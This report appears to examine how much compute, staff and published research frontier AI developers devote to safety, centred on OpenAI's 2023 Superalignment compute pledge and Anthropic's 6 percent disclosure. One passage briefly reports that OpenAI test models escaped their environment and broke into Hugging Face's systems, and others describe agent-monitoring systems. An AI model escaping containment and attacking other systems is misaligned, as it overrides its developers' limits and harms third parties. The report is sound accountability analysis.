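Fortune and The New Yorker may have spoken to some of the same people, and neither report includes budget records that an outsider could check. Former members of a disbanded team may also hold a grudge. But Fortune's sources spoke despite fearing they would lose their jobs or their shares in the company, and Leike complained about compute under his own name. The team very likely received far less than a fifth. The 1 to 2 percent range is less certain, partly because the sources may have been measuring against a total that was growing from month to month.

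The published testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026, adds little about the pledge. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another OpenAI safety team, testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that both her team and Superalignment would close, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). That date is probably wrong for Superalignment, because the press reported its closure in May 2024. When OpenAI's lawyers asked her about the company's need for compute, she replied that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Superalignment's plan did depend on compute, though the mission as a whole may not.

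In his October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever said he left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. In May 2026, a jury sided with OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Musk had accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders, so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its compute pledge.

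### OpenAI's answer

In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what percentage it did dedicate. Their letter, published on Senator Schatz's office website, left out the pledge's words "secured to date".

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that the company would continue to uphold its promise, NDTV reported. He wrote in his letter that the promise covered compute that OpenAI "had secured", and that it had always applied to safety work across the company, not to one team. Altman posted the next day that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of "the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". Neither said how much compute OpenAI had delivered.

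OpenAI has a fair point about the team, since it said in 2023 that many teams would contribute. But the announcement was titled *Introducing Superalignment*, and its opening tied the compute to the new team's effort, so the team's members understandably expected to get most of it.

The change of purpose is harder to defend. Both versions of the 2023 pledge were about superintelligence. OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work to make ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation. "Safety efforts across the entire company" would include all of that work, so OpenAI could count compute it was going to use anyway toward the pledge.

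Altman's version also made the promise larger in one respect, probably by accident. It left out "secured to date", so it reads as a fifth of whatever compute OpenAI has now. An outsider trying to hold the company to its pledge in August 2024 would have had to choose between a shrinking share of compute for one research problem and a constant share for anything called safety.

OpenAI's reading also doesn't explain the refused requests. If the compute was for aligning superintelligence, the team that OpenAI called its chief bet on that problem should have had high priority for it. The refusals would make sense if other teams were using the promised compute for the same research, but OpenAI has never shown that they were.

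OpenAI may have given alignment research more compute since then. After The New Yorker's article, an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon replied that the company's alignment team was one of its "largest and most compute rich research programs", in a post that thezvi quotes. He works on that team, so he is well placed to know, but he also has an interest in defending it, and he gave no figure. He compared the team's work with what Superalignment had been doing, such as looking for deceptive behavior. thezvi thinks most of the team's work improves current and near-future models and is not a serious plan for superintelligence. They partly disagree about which research should count toward the pledge, and compute figures wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

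### How much compute did OpenAI promise?

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, or 5 percent a year. It could also have meant 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the pledged compute in the fourth.

These readings imply very different amounts of compute. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, and its total tripled every July after that. The tripling is an assumption, since OpenAI doesn't publish its total. The table shows how many units the pledge would provide each year under each reading, with the share of OpenAI's compute at the time in parentheses.

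| Reading of the pledge | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | Four years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, including later purchases | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |
| A fifth of the July 2023 total, every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 5 percent of the July 2023 total, every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
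| Most of it in the last year | 2 (2%) | 2 (0.7%) | 2 (0.2%) | 14 (0.5%) | 20 |
| *All of OpenAI's compute* | *100* | *300* | *900* | *2,700* | *4,000* |

A fifth of all compute, which many people thought OpenAI had promised, would be forty times as much compute as either of the two smallest readings. Even a fifth of the July 2023 total, delivered in full every year, would be only 2 percent of the compute OpenAI used over the four years. The share would fall more slowly if growth were slower: if the total doubled each year, a fixed 20 units a year would fall from 20 percent of the total in the first year to 10, 5 and 2.5 percent in the next three.

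The team existed only in the first of these years, so growth in OpenAI's total compute can't explain a share of 1 to 2 percent. If the total grew steadily toward its first tripling, OpenAI would have had about 250 units by May 2024, and a fifth of the July 2023 total, or 20 units, would still have been 8 percent of that.

A promise of 5 percent a year comes closer to the reported share. Five units would have averaged about 3 percent of the growing total during the team's ten months, falling to 2 percent by the end. This fits the reports only if the four people were describing the team's last weeks, or if OpenAI was growing faster than assumed here. A plan to provide most of the compute in the last year would easily fit the reported share, but it would be odd for a team that was supposed to solve its problem within those four years, because most of the chips would arrive when the work was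 nearly due.

OpenAI might keep its promise without much effort under the two readings that require the least compute. In the back-loaded example, it would need to devote about 0.5 percent of its compute to aligning superintelligence in the year to July 2027. If roon is right about the size of the current program, OpenAI may already have done more than that.

If any safety work counts, OpenAI could keep the promise even more easily, with a filter that its business customers might have demanded anyway. The filter that Larch needed cost 4 percent of its bill for serving customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers in 2025. If that were still true in 2026–27, a filter that took the same 4 percent would use 54 units that year, nearly three times the 20 units that the smallest readings of the pledge require over all four years.

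### Why nobody could call it broken

The pledge does better on the resource test than most safety frameworks because it specifies a percentage and a period. But outsiders couldn't convert the percentage into a number of chips without knowing OpenAI's total, and even the team had no agreed way to calculate the amount.

The four-year period gave little protection either, because it had no interim deadlines. BP's cuts to its low-carbon budget were obvious because BP had published an annual figure. OpenAI could turn down requests for chips quarter after quarter without missing a deadline, and it could close the team with more than three years left. Had it promised 5 units a year and reported its progress every July, a shortfall would have shown up by July 2024. This would have been easy for OpenAI, which already reviewed its compute budgets every quarter.

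Sutskever and Leike were responsible for the research, but executives above them controlled the chips. That may not have mattered much as long as Sutskever had influence. After he left, nobody with authority over the budget had a duty to defend the team's share, and the team had nobody outside the company to appeal to. Five senators could write to ask OpenAI what percentage of its compute went to safety, but the company didn't have to give a figure.

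OpenAI let people believe it had promised a constant share of its compute. Even NDTV's report on OpenAI's reply to the senators described the pledge as 20 percent of the company's computing resources. Promising a fixed amount can be sensible, because a growing company then doesn't have to find more and more chips for a team that may not need them, but a company that wants credit for such a promise should publish the amount.

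### Did OpenAI mean it?

The shortfall doesn't show what OpenAI intended in 2023, partly because the people who later refused the chips weren't the ones who had made the promise. Leike and Sutskever wrote the announcement and plainly wanted the compute. Altman and the other executives may have expected to provide it, hoped it would become affordable later, or never taken the figure seriously.

Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". It gave researchers who worried about safety a reason to stay, and OpenAI got that benefit immediately but could put off providing the compute for years. The New Yorker estimated that the promised compute might be worth more than a billion dollars. The promise would have been very attractive both to a sincere company that wanted to keep good researchers and to an insincere one. As with Larch's unverified announcement,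 outsiders couldn't tell from the pledge alone whether the company was sincere.

Murati's reported remark that the commitment had never been realistic is more damaging. It suggests that at least one senior executive had stopped treating the figure as binding, if she ever had. But it doesn't show when she formed this view or whether Altman shared it, and it reached the public through journalists. Sutskever, discussing a memo he had written on Altman, said in his deposition that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation", and that description fits Murati's remark too.

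The disagreement over when the refusals began matters most here. If the team was well supplied with compute until November 2023 and then got less, OpenAI probably made the promise in good faith and let it lapse when its main advocate lost his influence. Burgelman and Bower described priorities fading in a similar way at ordinary companies. If the refusals began in the first weeks, it is harder to believe that the executives ever intended to provide the compute, though they might still have planned to do so in the last year. Five of Kahn's sources thought the problem had grown worse after the board crisis, but it could have begun earlier.

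In response to Leike's resignation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained the change of course by saying they wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. A company may reasonably change its mind about which research is most useful. But they didn't say that this changed the compute pledge, and within three months OpenAI told the senators that it was still upholding the pledge.

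OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets from the second half of 2023 would be strong evidence of what it intended. Whether it has kept the pledge is a simpler question, which OpenAI could answer by July 2027 if it published how much compute it had secured as of July 2023 and how much it has since used for aligning superintelligence.

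## How much compute goes to safety now?

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6 percent of its AI research compute in one week of July. Five senators had earlier tried and failed to get a similar figure from OpenAI. In August, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system added about 20 percent to the compute needed for some of its work. The two percentages can't be used to rank the companies, because Anthropic's is a share of all its AI research compute, while OpenAI's is relative to the compute for only the work being monitored.

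### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* came out on 17 September, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down together. It covers how much of Anthropic's research is now done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and how it allocates compute. Anthropic says it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

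The estimate covers 13 to 20 July. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic left out two kinds of work that might have raised it: research that improved both a model's abilities and its safety, and running safety classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic therefore calls the figure conservative.

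Leaving out the mixed work lowers the figure but makes it more informative, because the remaining research should mostly have less commercial value. But Anthropic decided for itself which projects to leave out, and reclassifying a few large borderline projects could change the figure considerably.

One week is a small sample. Suppose safety research took 12 percent of Larch's research compute in the twelve weeks before its releases, when it tests new models, and 4.2 percent in the other forty. Safety's share for the year would be 6 percent, but no single week would match that figure. Anthropic also published its estimate two months after the week it covers, so it could have picked a flattering week. There is no sign that it did, and it hopes to keep publishing such data, which would soon make any unusual week stand out.

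Anthropic describes these measurements as prototypes that still need independent verification and a method other developers can share. It plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this work had begun.

### The accompanying 12 percent

Anthropic's disclosure also included a figure of about 12 percent, which news outlets interpret differently. IT之家 and 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, a report from a Chinese business news outlet, both describe it as the share of compute for AI-driven research that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead describes it as the share of all AI research compute that went to AI-driven research on any topic.

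Both readings are arithmetically possible. If the company used 100 units of research compute, 6 went to safety. On EconoTimes' reading, AI-driven research used 12 units, and an unknown part of those may have gone to safety. On the other reading, 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research went to safety. AI-driven research could then have used at most 50 units, since 12 percent of anything larger would exceed the 6 units that safety received, and less than 6 percent of the compute for the company's other research would have gone to safety.

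EconoTimes is probably right. It reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, which would require measuring that share first. The Chinese reports appeared within hours of each other and word the point almost identically, so they may not be independent. The news coverage can't settle the question, but on either reading the safety share of Anthropic's research as a whole is 6 percent, and the 12 percent figure is not a higher estimate of that share.

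### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then introduced a system to monitor its riskiest work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, and that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring.

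The share of OpenAI's compute this uses depends on how much work the system covers, and Constantin gives no figure for that. The table assumes a company uses 100 units of compute before monitoring.

| Work the monitoring covers | Extra compute for monitoring | Monitoring as a share of the new total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 1 unit | 1.0% |
| 25 units | 5 units | 4.8% |
| 50 units | 10 units | 9.1% |
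| All 100 units | 20 units | 16.7% |

Monitoring could therefore use anywhere from a tiny fraction of OpenAI's compute to about a sixth of it. Even if OpenAI had published the coverage, the result would not be comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent, which includes research but not classifiers, because OpenAI's figure covers only monitoring. OpenAI's figure is also unrelated to the 20 percent it pledged in 2023, although the numbers match.

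Anthropic monitors its own agents too. In August 2026, its real-time system checked more than a billion of their decisions before they took effect and blocked roughly one in 47,000. Each week, another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts for further checks and passed the 50 or so most serious to people. Checking a billion decisions must take a fair amount of compute, but the reports don't give a figure or show whether any of it is included in the 6 percent.

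An overhead has the advantage of growing with the work, unlike a fixed pledge. If OpenAI doubles the amount of risky training it does, it has to double the compute for monitoring, whereas its 2023 pledge shrank relative to the rest of the company's work. OpenAI could still reduce that compute by deciding that less of its work is risky, or by using a smaller and less capable monitor. The overhead is also only modest evidence of sincerity, because any developer whose models had just broken into another company would have strong reasons to watch them more closely, whatever it thought about the longer-term dangers of AI.

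### How one company could report several shares

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers regularly publish how they divide their compute, and gives a made-up example. In the example, capability research takes 64 of 100 units, other research takes 4, and classifiers that check for misuse take 4. Another 7 are idle because chips are broken, newly installed or held in reserve. The remaining 21 serve customers, including 2 whose output the company later uses for training.

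If outsiders treat the 4 units of other research as safety research, the company could truthfully report any of these figures:

| What it counts as safety | What it divides by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | All compute | 4 ÷ 100 = 4% |
| Research only | Research compute | 4 ÷ 68 = 5.9% |
| Research and classifiers | All compute | 8 ÷ 100 = 8% |
| Research and classifiers | All compute except idle chips | 8 ÷ 93 = 8.6% |

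The highest figure is more than twice the lowest, even though nothing about the company has changed. Dean and Larsen calculated the 5.9 percent in roughly the way Anthropic calculated its 6 percent, but their numbers are illustrative and do not describe Anthropic or any other real developer.

Treating "other research" as safety research is also only an approximation. Dean and Larsen count any project that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. Their 64 units of capability research could include a lot of safety work. If 3 of those units went to projects with both effects, counting them as safety research would raise the safety share to 7 units out of 68, or 10.3 percent. The 4 units of "other research" could also include work that has little to do with safety, such as a study of how people use chatbots. If that took 1 unit, excluding it would lower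 the share to 3 out of 68, or 4.4 percent.

The choice of total affects the trend in safety's share as well as its level. Suppose the company switches on its 7 idle units and gives them all to capability research. Safety's share of all compute stays at 4 percent, but its share of research compute falls from 5.9 to 5.3 percent. In another of Dean and Larsen's examples, a company that is deliberately slowing down gives only 20 units to capability research and uses 51 to serve customers. If safety research stayed at 4 units, its share of research compute would rise to about 17 percent. The safety team would have no more compute than before, but the change would still be a real improvement for anyone who wants safety research to keep pace with capabilities.

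Safety's share of research compute is a better guide to a developer's priorities than its share of all compute, because safety and capability researchers compete for the same chips. A developer's total compute is also hard to define when its models run on other companies' clouds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Microsoft may use up to a quarter as much compute to run OpenAI's models for its own customers as OpenAI uses altogether. If OpenAI spent 5 percent of its own compute on safety, including Microsoft's could reduce that share to 4 percent. Safety's share of research compute would not change, because Microsoft uses that compute to run finished models.

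Spending on classifiers should be reported separately from spending on research. Classifiers protect the public, so leaving them out understates what a developer spends on safety. But their cost rises with sales, so a company that combines the two could appear to be investing more in research when it is only selling more.

### How many chips is 6 percent?

Even a small percentage of a frontier developer's compute is a large amount. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range of 842,000 to 1.7 million. Research took about 60 percent of the company's compute spending that year. If its chips were divided in the same proportion, 6 percent of the research portion would be about 43,000 H100s, with a range of 30,000 to 62,000. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's entire fleet, including everything that served ChatGPT, was 103,000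 at the end of 2023.

The estimate could be too high. Epoch AI based its total for Anthropic mainly on a memo from OpenAI to its investors, which put Anthropic's data center capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 was only about 42 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations for the gap, such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year. If spending were the better guide, the safety portion would be closer to 26,000 H100s. But Anthropic has added a lot of compute since December 2025, so the true number in July 2026 was probably higher than either estimate.

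Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, or about $770 million a week. If research took 40 to 60 percent of that, and safety took 6 percent of research compute, the safety share would cost $18 million to $28 million a week, or roughly $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year.

Fast growth also makes percentages hard to compare over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so 1 percent of it rose from about 1,000 H100s to about 17,000. A safety team whose share fell by half over those two years would still have more than eight times as much compute. Whether that was enough depends on whether the dangers grew as fast as the compute did, which a percentage doesn't measure.

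### Does safety research need less compute?

Anthropic argues that measuring compute understates its safety work, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. This is plausible. Larch's thorough test for biological dangers needed 300,000 chip-hours, or about 200 chips running for two months. With 43,000 H100s, Anthropic could run about 200 such tests at once.

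Safety's share of a developer's research compute can be much lower than its share of researchers. Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, 20 of them working on safety, and each capability researcher uses four times as much compute as each safety researcher. Safety would then take 5.9 percent of research compute. If every researcher used the same amount, that share would correspond to about six safety researchers.

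In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. He counted informing the public and arguing for regulation among those efforts. These activities need almost no compute, so the 6 percent figure neither confirms nor refutes his claim.

But a low share can also mean that safety researchers wanted more compute and didn't get it. OpenAI refused some of its Superalignment team's requests for compute, so anyone who measured only what the team used might have concluded that its research needed little compute. A team's compute use is evidence of what it needs only if managers grant most of its requests.

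The Superalignment team worked at a different company two to three years before Anthropic's estimate, so its experience doesn't show that Anthropic's researchers were short of chips in July 2026. Anthropic could support its argument that safety work needs less compute by publishing how much its safety teams requested. If they requested 6.5 percent and got 6, their work probably needs less. If they requested 12, the 6 percent reflects a management decision, which might be reasonable, rather than the nature of safety research.

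If safety research needs little compute, developers also have one less excuse for refusing to give it more. Raising the safety share of Larch's compute from 6 to 8 percent would give its safety team a third more compute, while everyone else would lose about 2 percent of theirs.

The argument that a shortage of good researchers limits what safety teams can do with more compute will probably weaken as AI does more of the research. A safety team that is short of people can now use compute to run AI agents on some of its problems. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led about 26 percent of its AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and 吕 reports that about 30,000 agents were running inside the company at any moment. People still set the goals and checked the results, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, so the supply of researchers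 still limits safety teams, but less than it did a year ago. A developer that gives agents mostly to its capability researchers would widen the gap between capability and safety research.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Neither Epoch AI's estimates nor the coverage of Anthropic's disclosure gives the share of compute that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Microsoft uses for safety. 吕 describes Anthropic as the first to disclose its compute shares, which suggests that none of the four had published a comparable breakdown by September 2026, though one of them may have given a partial figure somewhere less prominent.

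To give a sense of scale, the table shows 1 percent of each developer's total compute at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents. The totals come from Epoch AI, whose list doesn't include Microsoft.

| Developer | 1 percent of all compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17,400 | 12,500–21,900 |
| Google DeepMind | 15,800 | 10,100–25,500 |
| Anthropic | 11,900 | 8,400–17,200 |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 10,000 | 6,100–16,400 |
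| xAI (SpaceXAI) | 6,200 | 5,500–7,000 |

Given these differences in total compute, Google DeepMind could give safety a smaller percentage than Anthropic and still run more safety experiments. xAI would need to give safety almost twice Anthropic's percentage to provide the same number of chips. The percentage is better evidence of a company's priorities, but how much safety research it can do depends more on the number of chips.

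Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are parts of larger companies, so they would also have to decide which compute to count in the total. Google DeepMind's safety share could be quite different depending on whether the total included a video model or a system that ranks search results.

吕 expects Anthropic's disclosure to put pressure on its competitors, since companies that stay silent may now look as if they are hiding something. But the pressure is weak while each company can choose its own definition of safety compute. A competitor whose true share is 3 percent could report 10 percent by counting classifiers and mixed research and leaving idle chips out of the total.

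## What do staffing and money show?

Few developers publish estimates of their safety compute like Anthropic's, so outsiders who want to compare companies have to rely on staff, publications and accounts. In an April 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked the developers it grades how many technical staff worked in their safety research teams. Only one gave a number, although staff look the easiest of the three to count.

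### What the companies disclosed

The Future of Life Institute asked nine companies to name each team that worked mainly on technical safety and to describe its work, separating work on current products from longer-term research. It also asked for the approximate number of full-time researchers and engineers, without counting anyone twice. Five of the companies returned the survey.

| Developer | Safety teams it named | Technical staff |
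|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight subteams and projects | Not given |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | Not given |
| Meta | A preparedness, red teaming and alignment team; an AI security team | Not given |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | 10 or more |
| Google DeepMind | No answer to this question | Not given |

A list of teams is weak evidence of how many people work on safety. Larch could truthfully list eight safety teams even if each had only one researcher. Some of the eight entries on OpenAI's list are projects, so the same people may work on several of them.

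Z.ai, the only company that gave a number, said its Safety Center has ten or more staff. They work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, so they are not comparable to a team that studies whether future models will deceive their developers.

xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition of the index. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team and advised it to build a substantial one.

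### Outside counts

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of her column, she estimated that about 373 people worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

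These numbers are rough. Mentat points out that Olson's count has no definition of a safety role. The 3.4 percent is a share of all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. If three in ten employees did research, and all 373 safety staff were among them, safety staff would make up about 11 percent of researchers.

Safety's share of all staff can fall even if a company never cuts its safety team. Mentat mentions a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. OpenAI would then need almost 400 safety staff to keep the share it had in March.

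*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an earlier count, put the whole field of technical AI safety, including companies and research institutes, at the equivalent of 604 full-time staff in 2025. Olson probably included some jobs that this count left out. If both counts used the same definition, the four companies would employ about three-fifths of the field.

### Job postings

Hiring pages are public and show what kinds of staff a company wants next. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified the open roles at several developers in early March 2026.

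| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Denain and Hutcheson don't give a separate figure for safety, but their data limit how many of OpenAI's openings could have been in safety research. OpenAI had 21 openings connected with its own chips, which made up 3 percent of its postings. That implies about 700 openings in total, with roughly 50 in research and 200 in sales. Even if half the research openings were for safety, OpenAI would have been advertising about eight sales roles for every safety research role.

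A broader definition of safety gives a much higher figure. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an unsigned website, classified job postings from 25 developers in May 2026 and counted 58 "trust and safety" roles at OpenAI, compared with 195 in sales. Those 58 roles were about 9 percent of OpenAI's openings, a larger share than Denain and Hutcheson found for all research two months earlier. But trust and safety staff mostly stop people from abusing a product, and a company needs more of them as it gains users. The website attributes the openings to the requirements of government contracts, but this is a guess about OpenAI's motives.

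In March, Anthropic was recruiting a policy expert on chemical weapons and explosives, and OpenAI was expanding the team that forecasts and tests for catastrophic risks, according to Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists*. By July, OpenAI was offering a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026).

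Salaries at that level are still small compared with the cost of compute. A hundred researchers at the top of OpenAI's range would cost $44.5 million a year in base pay. Anthropic probably spends that much on compute for safety research in about two weeks, judging by its 6 percent estimate and its total spending. Pay in shares would add a lot to the cost of researchers. Base pay alone is unlikely to stop companies of this size from hiring more of them, though a shortage of qualified people might.

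Job openings are an unreliable measure of how many people a team employs. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one posting may lead to ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. It could also be replacing people who left. A trend would be more useful than a single month's count, and Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, which it updated on 25 November 2026. Anyone could define a safety role and use the archive to see whether the share of such roles rises or falls.

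### Published research

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke tried to measure safety's share of what the leading developers publish. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. OpenAI's posts went back to 2016 and Anthropic's to 2021, while the DeepMind index started in 2023.

Finke gave the titles to a language model, Gemini Flash 3, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted an item as safety research if its estimated probability of being about safety was above 50%. He then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

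Anthropic's safety share fell, OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke thought people who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by recent output might rank them equally. But the 90 percent confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, and he warned that the lists were not comparable. Adding a paper to an index is a smaller step than putting a post on a company's website, and OpenAI seems more selective about its posts than Anthropic.

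Readers who commented on Finke's study also pointed out that it left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which carries many safety posts that don't appear on the company's main research page. Such an omission can change the result a great deal. Suppose Larch publishes 40 posts on its main site, 12 of them about safety, and another 20 on a safety blog. Finke's method would put Larch's safety share at 30 percent if it covered only the main site and 53 percent if it covered both.

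Another commenter noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share. None of the three companies publishes most of its work on making language models more capable, so the totals omit much of the research that competes with safety for staff and chips. The commenter concluded that Finke's question can't be answered from public sources. That seems right for the share of effort that goes to safety, though publications can still show whether a company produces any safety research.

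The Future of Life Institute counts only safety papers, which avoids the problem of choosing a total. Its list extends one by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman and includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from models acting against their developers' intentions. It excludes papers on hallucinations and the documents that accompany new models.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
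|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The list has no papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

Anthropic published nearly three times as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2023, but Finke found that safety's share of its posts was falling. Both could be true if its other publications grew faster. Google DeepMind published fewer safety papers each year from 2023 to 2025, but safety's share rose slightly in Finke's data.

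Neither measure is a good guide to how many staff work on safety, because one paper may take two people one month and another may take twenty people a full year. Companies can also hold papers back. Finke wrote that safety researchers he knew at Google DeepMind reported more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. His account is secondhand, but if it is true, the company does more safety research than it publishes.

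### Closed teams and departures

OpenAI has closed several safety teams, of which Superalignment was the best known. Safety staff also left more widely, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had himself left the company in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his account from that August that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 remained. He thought those who left had given up one by one.

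Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI and was no longer at the company when he made his count, but the article also names ten people who had left, so the loss was clearly large. Some people who worked on safety stayed. Goldman notes that other staff worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models, and that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. Two of those who left, Jan Leike and John Schulman, went to work on safety at Anthropic, so the industry did not lose them.

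In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, and moved its members elsewhere. In February 2026 it closed its small Mission Alignment team, made the team's leader "chief futurist" and reassigned the others. OpenAI called this a "routine reorganization", according to Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller*, a hostile blog post. The post accuses OpenAI of repeatedly forming safety teams to prove its commitment and dissolving them when they get in the way of new products. The closures are consistent with that accusation, but also with a company that reorganizes often and continues the work.

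Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week that same month. One was Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who warned in a resignation letter that "the world is in peril". Their reasons varied, and the OpenAI researcher who explained her resignation in The New York Times objected to advertising in ChatGPT. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) therefore oversimplifies by presenting the departures as those of researchers responsible for safety guardrails. Resignations can show what worries people inside a company, but without the number of new hires they don't show whether its safety staff shrank.

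Other companies have reorganized their safety work too. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in late 2023 and sent most of its members to work on generative AI. In October 2025, Meta cut staff who reviewed its products for risks, saying automated checks could do more of the work. Yet by mid-2026 it had the preparedness and alignment team it named in the survey.

Tracking only team closures would miss the growth in safety staff at Google DeepMind. Google split up its Responsible Innovation team in early 2024, around the time DeepMind was setting up a new organization for AI safety and alignment. In August 2024, the leaders of DeepMind's AGI safety team wrote that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by 37 percent so far in 2024. Together those increases would nearly double the team, but its leaders did not give its size.

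When a developer closes a safety team, it may be cutting the team's research or only moving it. Suppose a developer called Larch closes a team of 20 safety researchers. Two leave and 18 join product teams. If those 18 continue the same research full-time, Larch has lost 10 percent of the work. If their new managers let them spend only one day a week on it, Larch has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers left, a loss of 82 percent. Larch could describe either change as integrating safety throughout the company.

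The best way to tell these cases apart would be to compare records of staff time and chip-hours for the same projects before and after the closure. Without those records, an outsider could ask the former members what they now work on and check whether Larch replaced the two who left. It also matters whether anyone still has the old team's authority to request compute or object to a release. Papers published in the year after the closure are less helpful because they may report work the team had already finished.

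Moving safety researchers into product teams can be an improvement if it lets them find problems while a model is still in development. But there may then be no manager responsible for the total time they spend on safety work, so that time can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it.

### Safety in company accounts

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. The company tells investors that it must balance their financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty, which comes from its status as a public benefit corporation, gives directors a legal basis for spending money on safety but does not set a minimum.

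Standard financial accounts are poorly suited to showing what share of a company's spending goes to safety. Companies usually group costs by function, such as research and development, sales, and administration, so pay for safety and capability researchers goes under the same heading.

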